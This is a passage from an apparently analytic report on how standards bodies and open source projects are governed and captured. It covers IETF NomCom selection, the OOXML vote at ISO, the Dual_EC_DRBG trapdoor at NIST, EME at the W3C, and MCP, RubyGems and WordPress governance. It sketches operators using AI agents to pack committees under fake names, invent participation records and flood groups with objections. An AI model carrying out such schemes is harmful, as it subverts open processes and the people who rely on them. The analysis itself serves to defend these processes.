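Rough consensus gives chairs a lot of discretion. Steering group members appoint the chairs, so it matters who chooses the steering group. The IETF gives that job to a Nominating Committee, or NomCom, whose ten voting members are volunteers chosen at random. The committee proposes one candidate for each open post, and another body confirms them. The IETF's *NomCom 2026–2027* lists 14 posts to fill: seven on the steering group, six on the Internet Architecture Board, which sets long-term technical direction, and one on the trust that has held the IETF's intellectual property.

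*Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) lists three ways to qualify as a volunteer. A person can attend three of the last five meetings, in person or online, serve as a working group's chair or secretary within the past three years, or write or edit at least two IETF documents in the past five years.

The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the committee's chair held a public draw from 168 volunteers, using the combined winning numbers from lotteries in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia. Nobody could have known the numbers beforehand, and anyone could repeat the calculation. The committee may include at most two people with the same main employer. Five of the first 13 names drawn belonged to employees of Huawei companies, so the chair passed over three of them. Without the limit, Huawei employees would have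 taken four of the ten seats. That doesn't necessarily mean Huawei did anything improper, since a company that sends many engineers to the IETF will have many names in the draw.

The community can also remove leaders before their terms end. Under the IETF's recall rules, 20 people who qualify for the NomCom, no more than two of them from one employer, can petition to recall a leader. A separate committee, selected in the same way as the NomCom, investigates and can remove the leader by a three-quarters vote. No one has lost a post through recall, so it serves mostly as a deterrent.

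### Eighty volunteers with one master

Suppose 200 people volunteer for the NomCom and 80 of them secretly act for one party. What is the chance that the party gets at least six of the ten seats, and so a majority? Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k people from n. A committee with exactly i of the party's volunteers can come about in C(80, i) × C(120, 10 − i) ways. Adding these up for i from 6 to 10, and dividing by the number of possible committees, gives the answer:

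P(six or more) = [C(80, 6) × C(120, 4) + … + C(80, 10) × C(120, 0)] / C(200, 10) ≈ 0.16

With two fifths of the pool, the party has roughly a one-in-six chance of winning the six seats needed for a majority. If it kept that share every year, it would have about an even chance of winning a majority at least once in four years. Six seats may not be enough to control the committee, because the chair decides how large a majority a vote requires. Duke thinks seven members working together could almost certainly impose their will, and the party has about a 5% chance of winning seven or more seats.

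The employer limit changes these odds, depending on what the 80 volunteers declare.

| What the 80 declare | Most seats they can win | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|
| No connection to one another | 10 | 16% |
| Their real, shared employer | 2 | 0 |
| Three real employers that are secretly cooperating | 6 | About 5% |

(The last row assumes that the 80 are split as evenly as possible and that the other 120 volunteers all have different employers.)

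The limit therefore makes a takeover by one employer impossible if it is applied honestly. But the IETF does not routinely check what volunteers declare, and its rules rely on their "honor and integrity". The 80 in the example keep their loyalty secret, so they would be in the first row.

Agents would make the attack easier. Qualifying through attendance once took three trips of about five days each. Now that online attendance counts, Duke notes, qualifying can be free and take only the time to log in three times over at least eight months. One person could register under several names, which is harder to detect than a conspiracy because there are no accomplices to coordinate, and an agent could log in under all 80 names.

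Duke's main warning sign is a surge of volunteers nobody recognises. The IETF publishes the list, anyone can challenge it, and 80 strangers in a pool of 200 would stand out. They would stand out less if agents had spent the previous year posting sensible technical comments under those names. But the party would still have to fill the seats it won, and committee members spend months interviewing and discussing candidates.

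All three routes to eligibility refer to a person, so an agent could not openly volunteer today. If the IETF let agents take part under their own names, it would have to decide what to base its limit on instead of the employer. Under a limit of two agents per operator, the agents of five companies would count as independent even if all of them ran on one developer's model. A limit per model developer would prevent that, but it could also exclude organisations that have nothing in common except a supplier.

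### How open the IETF is in practice

Participation in the human process is far from equal. Bucknall and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of the IETF by Khare and others, which found that the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft documents from 2010 to 2019. These figures show that the right to take part doesn't guarantee influence. They don't prove that a clique makes the decisions, because volunteer projects often depend on a small core and authorship doesn't reveal whose objections succeeded.

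Money also affects who takes part. Participants speak as individuals, but companies employ some of them to work on standards full time, and contributors from a handful of companies proposed many of the key protocols. Registration for the November 2026 meeting cost between $950 and $1,300, before travel. Remote attendees get discounts, but a hospital technician would still need to find time to participate.

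Some barriers are cultural. Bucknall and colleagues quote the researcher Corinne Cath on "confrontational working practices" that keep out the views of non-profit organisations. The pump engineer might know more about pumps than anyone else on the list and still leave after a week of hostile replies.

Bucknall and colleagues value the IETF mainly for its random selection and its means of removing leaders, and they don't present it as a model of democracy. A few thousand technical people, who are not representative of anyone else, make decisions about infrastructure that billions use. Agents should be compared with this imperfect process, and it would be unfair to reject them for lacking a mandate that most human participants also lack.

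### When objections cost almost nothing

Rough consensus relies on objections taking some effort to make. Under Resnick's principles, the group has to address any substantive issue, even if the person who raised it does not care about the work and then disappears. This protects a lone engineer who has noticed something important, but it would also let anyone with an agent stall a group by raising issues with little effort.

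Suppose an agent posts 50 plausible objections to a draft, and an expert needs 20 minutes to check each one. The working group would spend nearly 17 hours checking objections that took the agent's operator a few minutes. Hilliard complained of the same imbalance in AI-written replies.

Agents would also defeat the chair's defence against recruited supporters. In Resnick's example, the hundred newcomers fell silent when the chair asked for their reasons. A hundred agents would each give a fluent and slightly different reason, and the chair would have to read all of them to learn whether any was new. Someone with a valid complaint, such as the pump engineer, might give up after facing a hundred polite rebuttals, and the issue would then look settled to the chair.

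Letting agents answer the objections as well would save the experts' time, but Resnick's test requires the group to have "honestly considered" them. If one set of agents raised the issues and another set answered them, the list could hold a complete record of argument and reply that no participant had thought about. Farrell and Feng expect such exchanges to drift towards gibberish. Better models make that less likely, but if nobody read a sensible exchange, the group still would not have considered the objections.

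The IETF could respond in several ways, none of which has much of a track record in standards work. It could require a named person to take responsibility for each objection, as many open source projects do for code. It could ask for evidence that a machine can check, such as a failing test. This would suit the "running code" tradition, but a hospital technician who knows only that the pumps stopped working could not easily supply such a test. Or chairs could use agents to group similar objections and link each to an earlier answer. That seems the most useful option, but it would shift some of the chair's judgement to the tool. If the tool filed the pump objection under "complaints about old devices, already answered", the group might never learn that patients were involved.

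### Whether agents have standing

Standing here means the right to have one's objection or approval taken into account. Resnick's principles suggest different answers for objections and approvals. A group can check an objection without knowing who made it. If an agent warns that a draft will congest the network, its identity doesn't affect whether the warning is correct, and the group would be foolish to ignore it on that basis.

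Even among people, a count of approvals does not establish consensus, and Resnick adds that a proposal met only with apathy has no useful consensus behind it, even if nobody objects. Support is informative when it comes from people who will build the protocol, run it or suffer from it. The five approvals in the library case show that five sets of tests found no fault, but not that anyone affected could accept the result.

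Opponents of giving agents standing in standards decisions can argue that an engineer who backs a bad protocol may have to maintain it for ten years and may lose the respect of colleagues, while an agent faces neither consequence. They can add that no constituency chose the agent and that its operator can run a thousand copies of it.

One reply is that human participants are not elected either. The IETF treats them as individuals and judges their arguments on the merits, even though some of them will never run the systems they design. Consequences could also fall on the operator, whose reputation would suffer if its agents wasted everyone's time. This reply works for objections but is weaker for approvals, because if an agent matters only through its operator, approvals from a thousand agents add nothing to the operator's own.

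The best argument for giving agents standing is that they could help include people who are now absent. A small network company cannot spare an engineer to follow dozens of mailing lists, and many capable engineers find it hard to argue in English. Farrell, who ignores messages that seem to come from AI, accepts that AI translation could open the IETF to many of them. In the library case, the hospital could have used an agent to watch for changes to the software on its servers, compare the proposal with a list of its equipment and object before the release, without needing a travel budget or an encryption expert.

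However, speaking for someone is different from guessing what they want. Feng, who uses AI to write in English, decides on a position first and then checks that the text expresses it. An agent set up to "represent hospitals" would have no such person deciding its position and checking its text, and a pump maker's competitor could set one up as easily as a charity could. Even a faithful user's message can change. Feng finds that AI drafts tend to hedge between positions and may understate what the author thinks, while Farrell complains that people who use AI seldom ask others what they mean. If many small organisations relied on the same few models, their separate concerns might sound alike on the list, and Farrell and Feng warn that this would narrow the range of views the discussion depends on. Large companies could also afford more and better agents, so the balance between large and small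 participants might not improve.

These objections don't apply equally to every agent. If the hospital runs the agent, tells it what equipment matters, and can correct or withdraw what it posts, any objection the agent raises is the hospital's own, and a working group has as much reason to answer it as to answer an email from the hospital's chief engineer. An agent that infers hospitals' interests from public documents can still alert the group to a problem, but it can't agree to a compromise or waive an objection for them, because no hospital has said it could accept the result.

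## How have standards bodies been captured?

Open procedures protect someone like the pump engineer only while the body that runs them still serves more than one party. Capture leaves the formal rules in place, which makes it hard to prove. It was at issue in three well-documented disputes, each involving a different route to influence. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the route was filling seats with allies. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it was supplying expertise that the body lacked, and at the W3C it was being able to leave and take the users along.

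### Filling seats: Office Open XML at ISO

Office Open XML (OOXML) is the file format of Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint. In 2006 Microsoft took it to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as a standard and sent it to ISO under a fast-track procedure. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. ISO already had a standard for office documents, the rival OpenDocument Format (ODF).

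On the fast track, countries vote on a finished text instead of drafting one together. According to ISO (2008), the text is approved if at least two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all national votes are against. Participating members are the countries that sign up for active work in the relevant committee. Abstentions don't count, so a country that switches from "no" to abstaining helps the proposal.

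The first vote ended in September 2007 and failed both tests, with 53% of participating members in favour and 26% of all votes against. After a five-day meeting in Geneva to discuss the comments, countries had 30 days to change their votes. The final result was 75% in favour and 14% against.

The clearest evidence of seat-filling comes from Sweden. Twenty-three companies joined the Swedish standards institute's committee shortly before it voted on OOXML, some as late as the day before (BetaNews, *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain*, 2007). Most were close to Microsoft. *Gouverner la standardisation par les changements d'arène* (Diaz, Dudouet et al., 2009) reports that the committee had seemed hostile to OOXML but approved it by 25 votes to 6, with three abstentions. Joining cost around €2,000, so the 23 new members' votes, a majority, cost about €46,000 in total.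 A Microsoft employee had emailed two partner companies, asking them to join and mentioning marketing support.

Jason Matusow, a Microsoft standards director, responded in a blog post, Microsoft's *Open XML*, that the employee had broken company policy and withdrawn the offer within hours, and that Microsoft had then told the Swedish institute. He added that the rules allowed companies to join late, that Google had also done so, and that IBM was recruiting opponents. Diaz and colleagues doubt that an employee would make such an offer alone, but say they have no tangible proof that Microsoft's management was involved.

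The institute annulled the vote. Linux Pro Magazine's *Swedish OpenXML Vote Declared Invalid* (2007) reports that the official reason was that one company had voted twice, not the newcomers. There was no time for another vote, so Sweden abstained.

Something similar may have happened among countries. Of the 41 participating members, 13 had not taken part in the earlier vote on ODF. Diaz and colleagues list how each country voted, so readers can recount the participating members' votes without those 13.

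| Vote | Yes | No | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007, all 41 | 17 | 15 | 9 | 53% |
| September 2007, without the 13 newcomers | 6 | 14 | 8 | 30% |
| March 2008, all 41 | 24 | 8 | 9 | 75% |
| March 2008, without the 13 newcomers | 14 | 6 | 8 | 70% |

Without the newcomers, OOXML would have lost the first vote heavily instead of narrowly, but it would still have passed both tests in the final vote. The decisive votes came from nine established members that switched to "yes", seven of them from "no". ISO says the Geneva meeting had dealt with enough of their concerns, while Diaz and colleagues point to lobbying. France moved from "no" to an abstention, and people involved there described political orders, dinner invitations and threats over jobs. Microsoft's French subsidiary, for its part, complained about a rush of last-minute voters on the other side. The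 evidence for the lobbying is testimony, and it doesn't rule out ISO's explanation. We also can't tell from the recount whether companies had packed the committees of other established members, as they had in Sweden.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. Delegates in Geneva had to settle 1,027 proposed responses to countries' comments, or one every two and a half minutes or less in a 40-hour week. South Africa complained that they had discussed only 67 and settled the rest by blanket voting. Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008) reproduces the reply from the heads of ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical standards. They noted that the delegates had approved this procedure themselves, by 29 votes to none. They also said it was up to the countries to judge whether they had received too much material in too little time, and that the countries had done so in the disputed vote.

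To proceed, an appeal needed the support of two thirds of the members of ISO's and the IEC's management boards. None got it, according to the announcement reprinted in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008). In IT Pro's *MS-OOXML*, Martin Bryan, who convened an ISO group, says that several other key ballots later failed because of members who had joined only for OOXML. The standard itself was not necessarily a mistake. *An economic analysis of standards competition* (Blind, 2011) argues that there were good economic reasons to have two document formats.

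### Supplying the expertise: Dual_EC_DRBG at NIST

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so computers need a good source of random numbers. Dual_EC_DRBG is an algorithm that turns a short random seed into a long series of bits that should look random. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, contributed it to NIST's 2006 standard for such algorithms, which included four of them. An ISO standard also included it.

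NIST publishes a draft, invites comments for 30 to 90 days and then decides how to respond. US law also requires it to consult the NSA, which has great expertise in cryptography but also intercepts communications, so it can benefit from a hidden weakness in a standard. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Dual_EC_DRBG, so its staff concentrated on the algorithms they understood and relied on the NSA for this one.

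The algorithm uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and keeps a secret number s. At each step it multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the digits of the resulting point's first coordinate. It then multiplies P by s, and the first coordinate of that point becomes the next secret number. If P and Q are random, nobody can work out the secret number from the output. But someone who chooses the points can pick a number d, keep it private and set P = dQ. Then:

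d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

Multiplying an output point by d therefore gives the next secret number, which lets an attacker predict all later output. The algorithm leaves 16 bits of each coordinate out of its output, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities to recover the point, which takes a computer very little time.

Researchers warned of this trapdoor in 2005, before NIST published the standard. In 2006 others showed that the output was slightly biased, which should have disqualified the algorithm. Leaving out more bits would have removed the bias and also made the trapdoor impractical, because each missing bit doubles the number of possibilities to check. The NSA said the change was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that. When the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote about the trapdoor in *Wired* in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers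 and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. The standard let users generate their own points, but NIST would validate an implementation only if it included the original ones.

In September 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to weaken encryption products and influence standards. Within days NIST advised against using the Dual_EC_DRBG algorithm, and later removed it from the standard. NIST also asked for an outside review, which produced the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). One reviewer, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, and that NIST had believed in good faith that there was none. A trapdoor was mathematically possible, and NIST's records show that the NSA supplied the algorithm.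 This evidence strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the NSA kept d, the secret number needed to use the trapdoor.

Few products may have relied on the algorithm, but Ron Rivest, another reviewer, told NIST that it had considerably damaged the agency's credibility, according to Threatpost. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015), who works at NIST, blames the agency's reliance on the NSA, an editing group that played down outside comments, a wish to keep existing products compliant, and poor records. NIST planned to list NSA co-authors as authors, respond publicly to every public comment, and require public analysis of NSA-designed algorithms. Kelsey expects such procedures to help only a little unless NIST also has more cryptographers of its own and changes its culture.

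### Being able to leave: Encrypted Media Extensions at the W3C

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) lets a web page play encrypted video through a decryption module attached to the browser. Film companies want this for digital rights management (DRM), which limits what viewers can do with a film. Several W3C members proposed EME in February 2012, according to W3C (2016). Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor and the W3C's Director at the time, ruled in September 2013 that it was within the W3C's scope.

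The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, objected. US law and similar laws elsewhere restrict bypassing DRM, even for security research or to make a video accessible to disabled people. The EFF offered to drop its opposition if members signed a covenant not to sue under those laws over EME unless they also had another legal claim, such as copyright infringement. Companies could still have sued pirates, but not researchers who had only bypassed the DRM.

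Under the W3C's process, members review a proposed standard and the Director rules on their objections. Tim Berners-Lee, then the Director, approved Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) in July 2017. The W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) answers seven groups of objections, on matters from privacy to archiving. On the covenant, it explains that the W3C had tried several times to find consensus and failed, and argues that a minority's request should not block work that members had approved without that condition.

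EFF (2017) appealed, arguing that the W3C had never put the covenant to its members. Both accounts can be true, since informal attempts to find consensus are not a formal call for it. An appeal goes to a vote if more than 5% of members ask for one, and this was the first in the W3C's history to reach a vote. The W3C reports that 108 members supported the Director's decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. The EFF resigned on the day the W3C published the standard.

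In its resignation letter, EFF argues that a core of EME's supporters imposed its will on everyone else. The W3C defends EME as safer, more private and more accessible than the plugins people had used before, and says that refusing it would have achieved nothing. Berners-Lee wrote in the W3C's *On EME in HTML5* that browser vendors "would just make it outside W3C". This was a prediction, and there is no public record of a browser company threatening to do so. The companies hardly needed to, because everyone knew they could. EFF didn't make a browser, so it took no users with it when it left.

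Browser companies also have many people in the W3C's groups. *Who shapes Web standards?* (Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz, 2025) found that in 2024, 20 of 397 organisations supplied half of the representatives in groups reserved for members, staff and invited experts. Google had 693 representatives across all the groups studied, about three times as many as Microsoft, which was second. Having more representatives may help a company in discussions, but each member organisation has one vote, so it can't explain the result of the appeal.

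EME looks more like a compromise made from a weak position than capture. The W3C followed its rules, and 65% of the members who took a side supported the decision. Its handling of the covenant is more doubtful. It never made the covenant a condition of approval, so nobody knows whether the companies would have left over it. A standards body that gives way whenever its largest adopters might leave will end up serving them, even if it can defend each decision separately.

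### How cheap agent labour would change each route

None of these cases involved AI agents, so the effect of agents on each route can only be inferred. Agents would make it easier to fill seats with members who seem genuine. The companies that joined the Swedish committee aroused suspicion partly because most had never shown any interest in standards. An agent could easily create a record of interest for such a company, as it could for NomCom volunteers. It could not give the company a second vote, so rules that allow one vote per company or country would still help. A standards body could also fix its list of voters on the day a proposal arrives. That would have kept out Sweden's late joiners, but it would not stop an attacker who had joined before the proposal arrived.

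Agents would also make drafting easier, so a company could overload a committee with a huge specification as easily as with objections. They could help reviewers too. A small country's delegation could have had agents check all 1,027 responses before the Geneva meeting and pick out the 20 that mattered most. But it would still have needed time on the agenda to discuss them, so longer texts should get longer reviews.

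Agents could do the most good where one party has nearly all the expertise. An agent could have shown NIST's staff how the trapdoor worked by choosing its own secret d and predicting the generator's output. But NIST had known about the possible trapdoor since 2005 and lacked the confidence to overrule the NSA, so an agent's analysis would have helped only if someone at NIST had been willing to act on it. Agents could also create a new dependence. If a standards body and its critics all consulted the same developer's model, they would depend on that developer as NIST once depended on the NSA.

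Felten's review suggests that NIST, if it kept the algorithm at all, could have reduced the need to trust experts by choosing P and Q in public with a random procedure that anyone could check. The IETF selects its Nominating Committee in much this way. Choosing constants like this would also work for an AI agent's proposal, whoever trained the agent.

Agents also make it easier to leave, because they reduce the work of maintaining a separate version, or fork. De Icaza's team already does this with its own copy of the Godot engine. In the library case, the hospital could have an agent maintain a fork that still supports the old protocol, if it accepted the protocol's known weaknesses. That would keep the pumps connected but give the hospital no influence over the main library. The browser maker and the phone manufacturer could move millions of users to a fork with their next automatic update,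 and the remaining maintainers would know that before any discussion began.

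## Who controls open source projects and the foundations behind them?

A company that leaves an open source project can take a copy of the code, because the licence lets anyone copy, change and republish it. The licence usually doesn't cover the project's name or its account in the package registry, the online service from which developers' tools download code. Users also don't have to switch to the company's copy. Control of a project therefore depends largely on who holds the name and the registry account, often different people, and on which version users choose.

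### Six levers of control

| Lever | What it lets the holder do |
|---|---|
| The right to merge | Decide which changes go into the code |
| The release keys | Sign a new version, so that users' computers accept it as genuine |
| The package registry account | Publish a version under the name that users already install |
| The trademark | Decide who may use the project's name |
| The money | Pay for maintainers and servers, or stop paying |
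| The right to amend the rules | Change who holds the other five |

On a site like GitHub, administrators decide who has the right to merge, so one administrator can take it away from everybody else in minutes.

The levers are separate, so maintainers can give agents some and keep the rest. In the invented case, the agents merged the removal of the old protocol, and the release went out before anyone had read the proposal. If the maintainers had kept the release keys, a person would have had to sign the new version first. This check helps only if the person reads what they sign, and someone who signs 40 releases a month may stop reading. The right to amend the rules matters more in the long run, because agents that held it (level 4) could give themselves the release keys.

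### Four ways to make decisions

In the simplest model, a founder has the final say. Programmers call such a person a "benevolent dictator for life". One example is Matt Mullenweg, who co-founded the publishing system WordPress in 2003 and went on to lead it. A founder can settle arguments quickly and keep the design consistent, but everyone else depends on the founder's judgement.

In Kubernetes, by contrast, active contributors elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms, as Bucknall and colleagues describe. They can vote out a member they dislike, but people who only use the software have no vote. If agents counted as contributors, one operator could fill the electorate with thousands of its own agents.

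In Apache Software Foundation projects, a single vote against a code change blocks it, provided the objector has a binding vote and gives a technical reason. A pump engineer with a binding vote could therefore have stopped the library from dropping the old protocol until the others had dealt with the problem. The rule depends on people using vetoes sparingly, but an agent could produce a plausible technical reason against every change it saw. Releases cannot be vetoed, and need at least three votes in favour and more for than against.

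In the fourth model, companies pay for a foundation and get seats on the board that decides how to spend the money. The Linux Foundation runs many funds of this kind. The board usually leaves technical decisions to the projects, so a company with a board seat can still lose an argument about the code. One of the newest funds oversees rules that AI agents depend on.

### The Agentic AI Foundation and the Model Context Protocol

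Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It gives agents a single format for using outside tools, such as databases or code repositories, so developers don't have to connect each agent to each tool separately. By February 2026 there were over 70,000 potential MCP servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents. Bucknall and colleagues note that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which it founded with OpenAI, Google and other companies under the Linux Foundation.

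The AAIF's board controls the budget and reviews new projects. Eight "platinum" members each appoint one person to the board and one to the technical committee: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold members, the next tier, share one board seat, and silver and associate members have none. The foundation had 305 members on 22 October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), so fewer than 3% of members hold eight of the nine board seats.

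Other companies can't buy a platinum membership in the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). Its charter allows at most eight platinum members, and the foundation lists the $350,000 tier as unavailable. The Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation joined the $200,000 gold tier in the autumn. The cap prevents late joiners from packing the AAIF's board, as they packed the Swedish committee on OOXML, but it also keeps control with the current platinum members, all of which have been there since the launch.

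For the first three years, a platinum member that has contributed a project can also veto changes to the charter, new policies, a higher cap and the admission of more projects. Bucknall and colleagues say Anthropic, Block and OpenAI hold this veto, which should expire around December 2028. The foundation has still grown. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* that donations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba in October brought the total to ten projects, up from three at the launch. Hugging Face and Alibaba are not platinum members, so their donations gave them no veto.

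The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has its own rules, and the foundation's board does not write the protocol. As of early December 2026, its governance page lists two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, and six other core maintainers. The leads hold their roles for life, can veto any decision, and can appoint and remove core maintainers.

Only the project's two leads can propose a change to these rules. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that just two people can decide to make the project more accountable, although strictly those two can only start the process. Two thirds of the core maintainers must also approve an amendment, and so must LF Projects, a company that belongs to the Linux Foundation. But the leads choose the core maintainers, and LF Projects can only reject an amendment that the leads have already proposed.

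The Model Context Protocol's rules also lack a clear way to remove a lead. A person can lose any role for misconduct or long absence after "appropriate review", but the project's description of its roles doesn't specify who would review a lead. Core maintainers can start a succession if they determine a lead is "unable to continue serving", which fits a serious illness better than a bad decision. PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, also has a lead with the final say, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

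The Model Context Protocol (MCP) reserves no seats for companies. Its roles belong to individuals, who keep them if they change jobs. One of the project's stated reasons for this is to prevent capture by a single organisation. The rule also protects a maintainer who disagrees with an employer. But when Bucknall and colleagues checked in October 2026, all the lead and core maintainers worked for the eight platinum companies. Several also hold posts at the foundation. For example, Nick Cooper of OpenAI is a core maintainer and sits on both the foundation's board and its technical committee.

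### How two similar foundations share out seats

The Linux Foundation also hosts the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), home of Kubernetes, and the PyTorch Foundation. This table combines two tables that Bucknall and colleagues compiled from the three charters.

| Seats | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board: platinum | One each, for at most eight members | One each | One each |
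| Board: gold | One in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Board: silver | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Board: others | None | Chairs of two technical bodies; two elected committers | One associate member; one from the technical council |
| Main technical committee | One per platinum member | Six chosen by the board, two by end users, one by project maintainers and two by the committee itself | One per platinum member, one per three gold members and one per project |

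The AAIF gained 33 silver members in the quarter to October 2026. At either of the other two foundations, those 33 alone would have been enough for three board seats.

The CNCF also has an advisory board for "end users", organisations that run the software without selling it. End users as a whole elect at least three of its members. A hospital that ran CNCF software could join as an end user and stand for one of those places. This is closer to what the hospital in the invented case needed than anything the AAIF or OpenSSL offers. But a hospital would have to know about the foundation, pay to join and find someone to attend.

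### The case for concentrated control

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deliberately limit the number of core maintainers and delegate more work to others, arguing that a small group keeps a fast-growing protocol coherent. In April 2026, when Delimarsky became a lead, they reported that the project's governance had held up well through two releases and a growing number of proposals (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That is their own assessment, but MCP did grow quickly without splitting into rival versions.

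The Agentic AI Foundation defends itself on grounds of neutrality, arguing that control by one organisation is a liability for infrastructure because developers need to trust that a standard won't change to suit someone else's plans. Control by eight competing companies is a real improvement on control by one. Anthropic cannot direct the foundation's budget alone, and anyone may watch the technical committee's meetings. But the eight also share some interests, such as leaving the work of security to the people who build tools rather than handling it in the protocol, and their rivalry would do little to protect anyone else where those interests align.

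In response to the argument about speed, Bucknall and colleagues say that only the three-year veto has an end date. If concentrated power were only for the period of rapid growth, the rules could specify when it ends. They worry that a lead could favour an employer's products or hold back a security measure, and the wider community would have no formal way to stop it. They don't claim that anyone has abused the power.

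Defenders can also point out that unhappy users are free to fork MCP. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a fork could compete, since many of the companies that might back one already support MCP through the foundation. They add that this defence considers only contributors. A patient whose records pass through an MCP server also has an interest in how the protocol is run, and can't do anything with a copy of the code.

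### Ruby Central and the RubyGems maintainers

Control over a project matters most when the people who share it disagree. Programmers who use the Ruby language install packages, called gems, with two tools, RubyGems and Bundler, which fetch most gems from a registry, RubyGems.org. Ruby Central, a non-profit that long concentrated on conferences, has helped pay for the registry from the start. In 2021 it merged with Ruby Together, which had funded the tools' maintainers. Brockmeier (2025), in *The RubyGems.org takeover*, found nothing in the merger agreement that gave Ruby Central control of the tools.

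By mid-2025, Ruby Central had the money, but the maintainers controlled the code. The projects had five administrators on GitHub, and Ruby Central's open source director, Marty Haught, was not one of them. In August, two of the five, André Arko and Samuel Giddins, announced a new tool, rv, that might one day replace RubyGems and Bundler. Giddins was leaving a job at Ruby Central. Arko had already resigned as an adviser there but was still paid to be on call for the registry.

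On 9 September another administrator, Hiroshi Shibata, gave Haught control of the projects and removed the other maintainers. Haught called the removal a mistake, and Shibata restored their access on 15 September. The maintainers had meanwhile started drafting formal governance rules. On 18 September Haught praised the draft and removed the projects' administrators again. Ruby Central also cut off the maintainers' access to the registry accounts that publish Bundler and RubyGems updates. One maintainer, Ellen Dash, publicly called it "a hostile takeover" the next day.

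Ruby Central said it was protecting the registry from software supply chain attacks. Its later account, *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026), is by Richard Schneeman, who joined its open source committee after the events. According to the report, Ruby Central wanted to end two departing engineers' access, but access to the live registry was closely tied to the GitHub permissions, and Ruby Central had no procedure for removing anyone. It also distrusted Arko, who had offered to cover on-call work for free in return for the registry's access logs, which contain personal data. Arko says he wanted only information about companies.

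The maintainers answer that the projects were never Ruby Central's to take. They had written policies, though thin ones, and had run the projects under them for years. Arko told Brockmeier that if Ruby Central wanted full control of some code, it could have forked the projects at any time. This reverses the usual argument, in which the people in charge tell their critics to fork. Ruby Central had money and a registry, but it still preferred the original projects, with their names and existing users.

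The two sides also disagree about whether a sponsor forced the decision. A board member, Freedom Dumlao, wrote that Ruby Central had to put controls in place by a deadline or lose funding. Arko says he was told directly that sponsors required his removal, and others identified the sponsor as Shopify. Ruby Central's executive director, Shan Cureton, denied that funding depended on the removals, and a former Shopify employee said two ex-colleagues denied any threat. According to schneems, Haught wrote on 26 August that he was already planning to speed up Arko's removal. In one account, a sponsor made the demand at a conference in September, so the plan probably didn't originate there, though a funding deadline could still explain the haste.

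The removals did not secure the registry. On 30 September Arko found that he still had the most powerful credentials for its servers, and told Haught. Ruby Central treated this as a security incident but found no evidence that anyone had copied data. It was difficult to remove one well-known person's access without a list of who had access to what. A project whose agents hold dozens of credentials will need that list before a dispute begins.

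In October 2025 Ruby Central handed the code of RubyGems and Bundler to the Ruby core team, led by the language's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto. Cureton said in *Ruby Central Statement on RubyGems & Bundler* that Ruby Central would keep the registry and share management of the tools. Nobody had consulted the removed maintainers, but Arko (2025) wrote that they were prepared to give Matsumoto their rights in the projects so that the code and the legal rights would be in one place.

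Development has continued under the new arrangement. *What's New in RubyGems/Bundler 4.1* (SHIBATA, 2026) describes a major release in November 2026. The personal dispute had not ended by 30 July 2026, when Arko wrote in *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy* (2026) that Ruby Central was still threatening to sue him and had not answered his latest offer. He claims to own the Bundler name, and he points out that Ruby Central's directors choose their own successors, so Ruby developers who object to what happened can't vote anyone out.

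### WordPress.org and WP Engine

The RubyGems dispute began between people who had different kinds of control over the project, whereas Mullenweg had most kinds of control over WordPress. He led the project and personally owned WordPress.org, the site from which WordPress installations get updates and plugins. He was also chief executive of Automattic, which had an exclusive commercial licence for the WordPress trademark from the non-profit WordPress Foundation.

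In September 2024 Mullenweg publicly accused WP Engine, a hosting company that competes with Automattic, of profiting from WordPress while contributing little to it and of confusing customers about the trademark. Automattic asked for 8% of WP Engine's revenue, either as a fee or as staff time spent on WordPress. WP Engine replied that its use of the name was lawful and that Mullenweg had threatened to ruin its reputation unless it paid. Mullenweg then blocked WP Engine from WordPress.org, arguing that a company with legal claims against him had no right to free services. As a result, WP Engine's customers could no longer update plugins in the normal way.

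In October WordPress.org took over the listing of Advanced Custom Fields, a popular plugin that WP Engine maintains, and replaced it with a modified copy under a new name. Mullenweg cited security and the need to remove advertising for a paid version. WP Engine objected that no one had ever taken an actively developed plugin from its creator in this way. The plugin's licence allowed anyone to copy the code, but control of the listing made the copy powerful because sites that updated through WordPress.org received it in place of the original.

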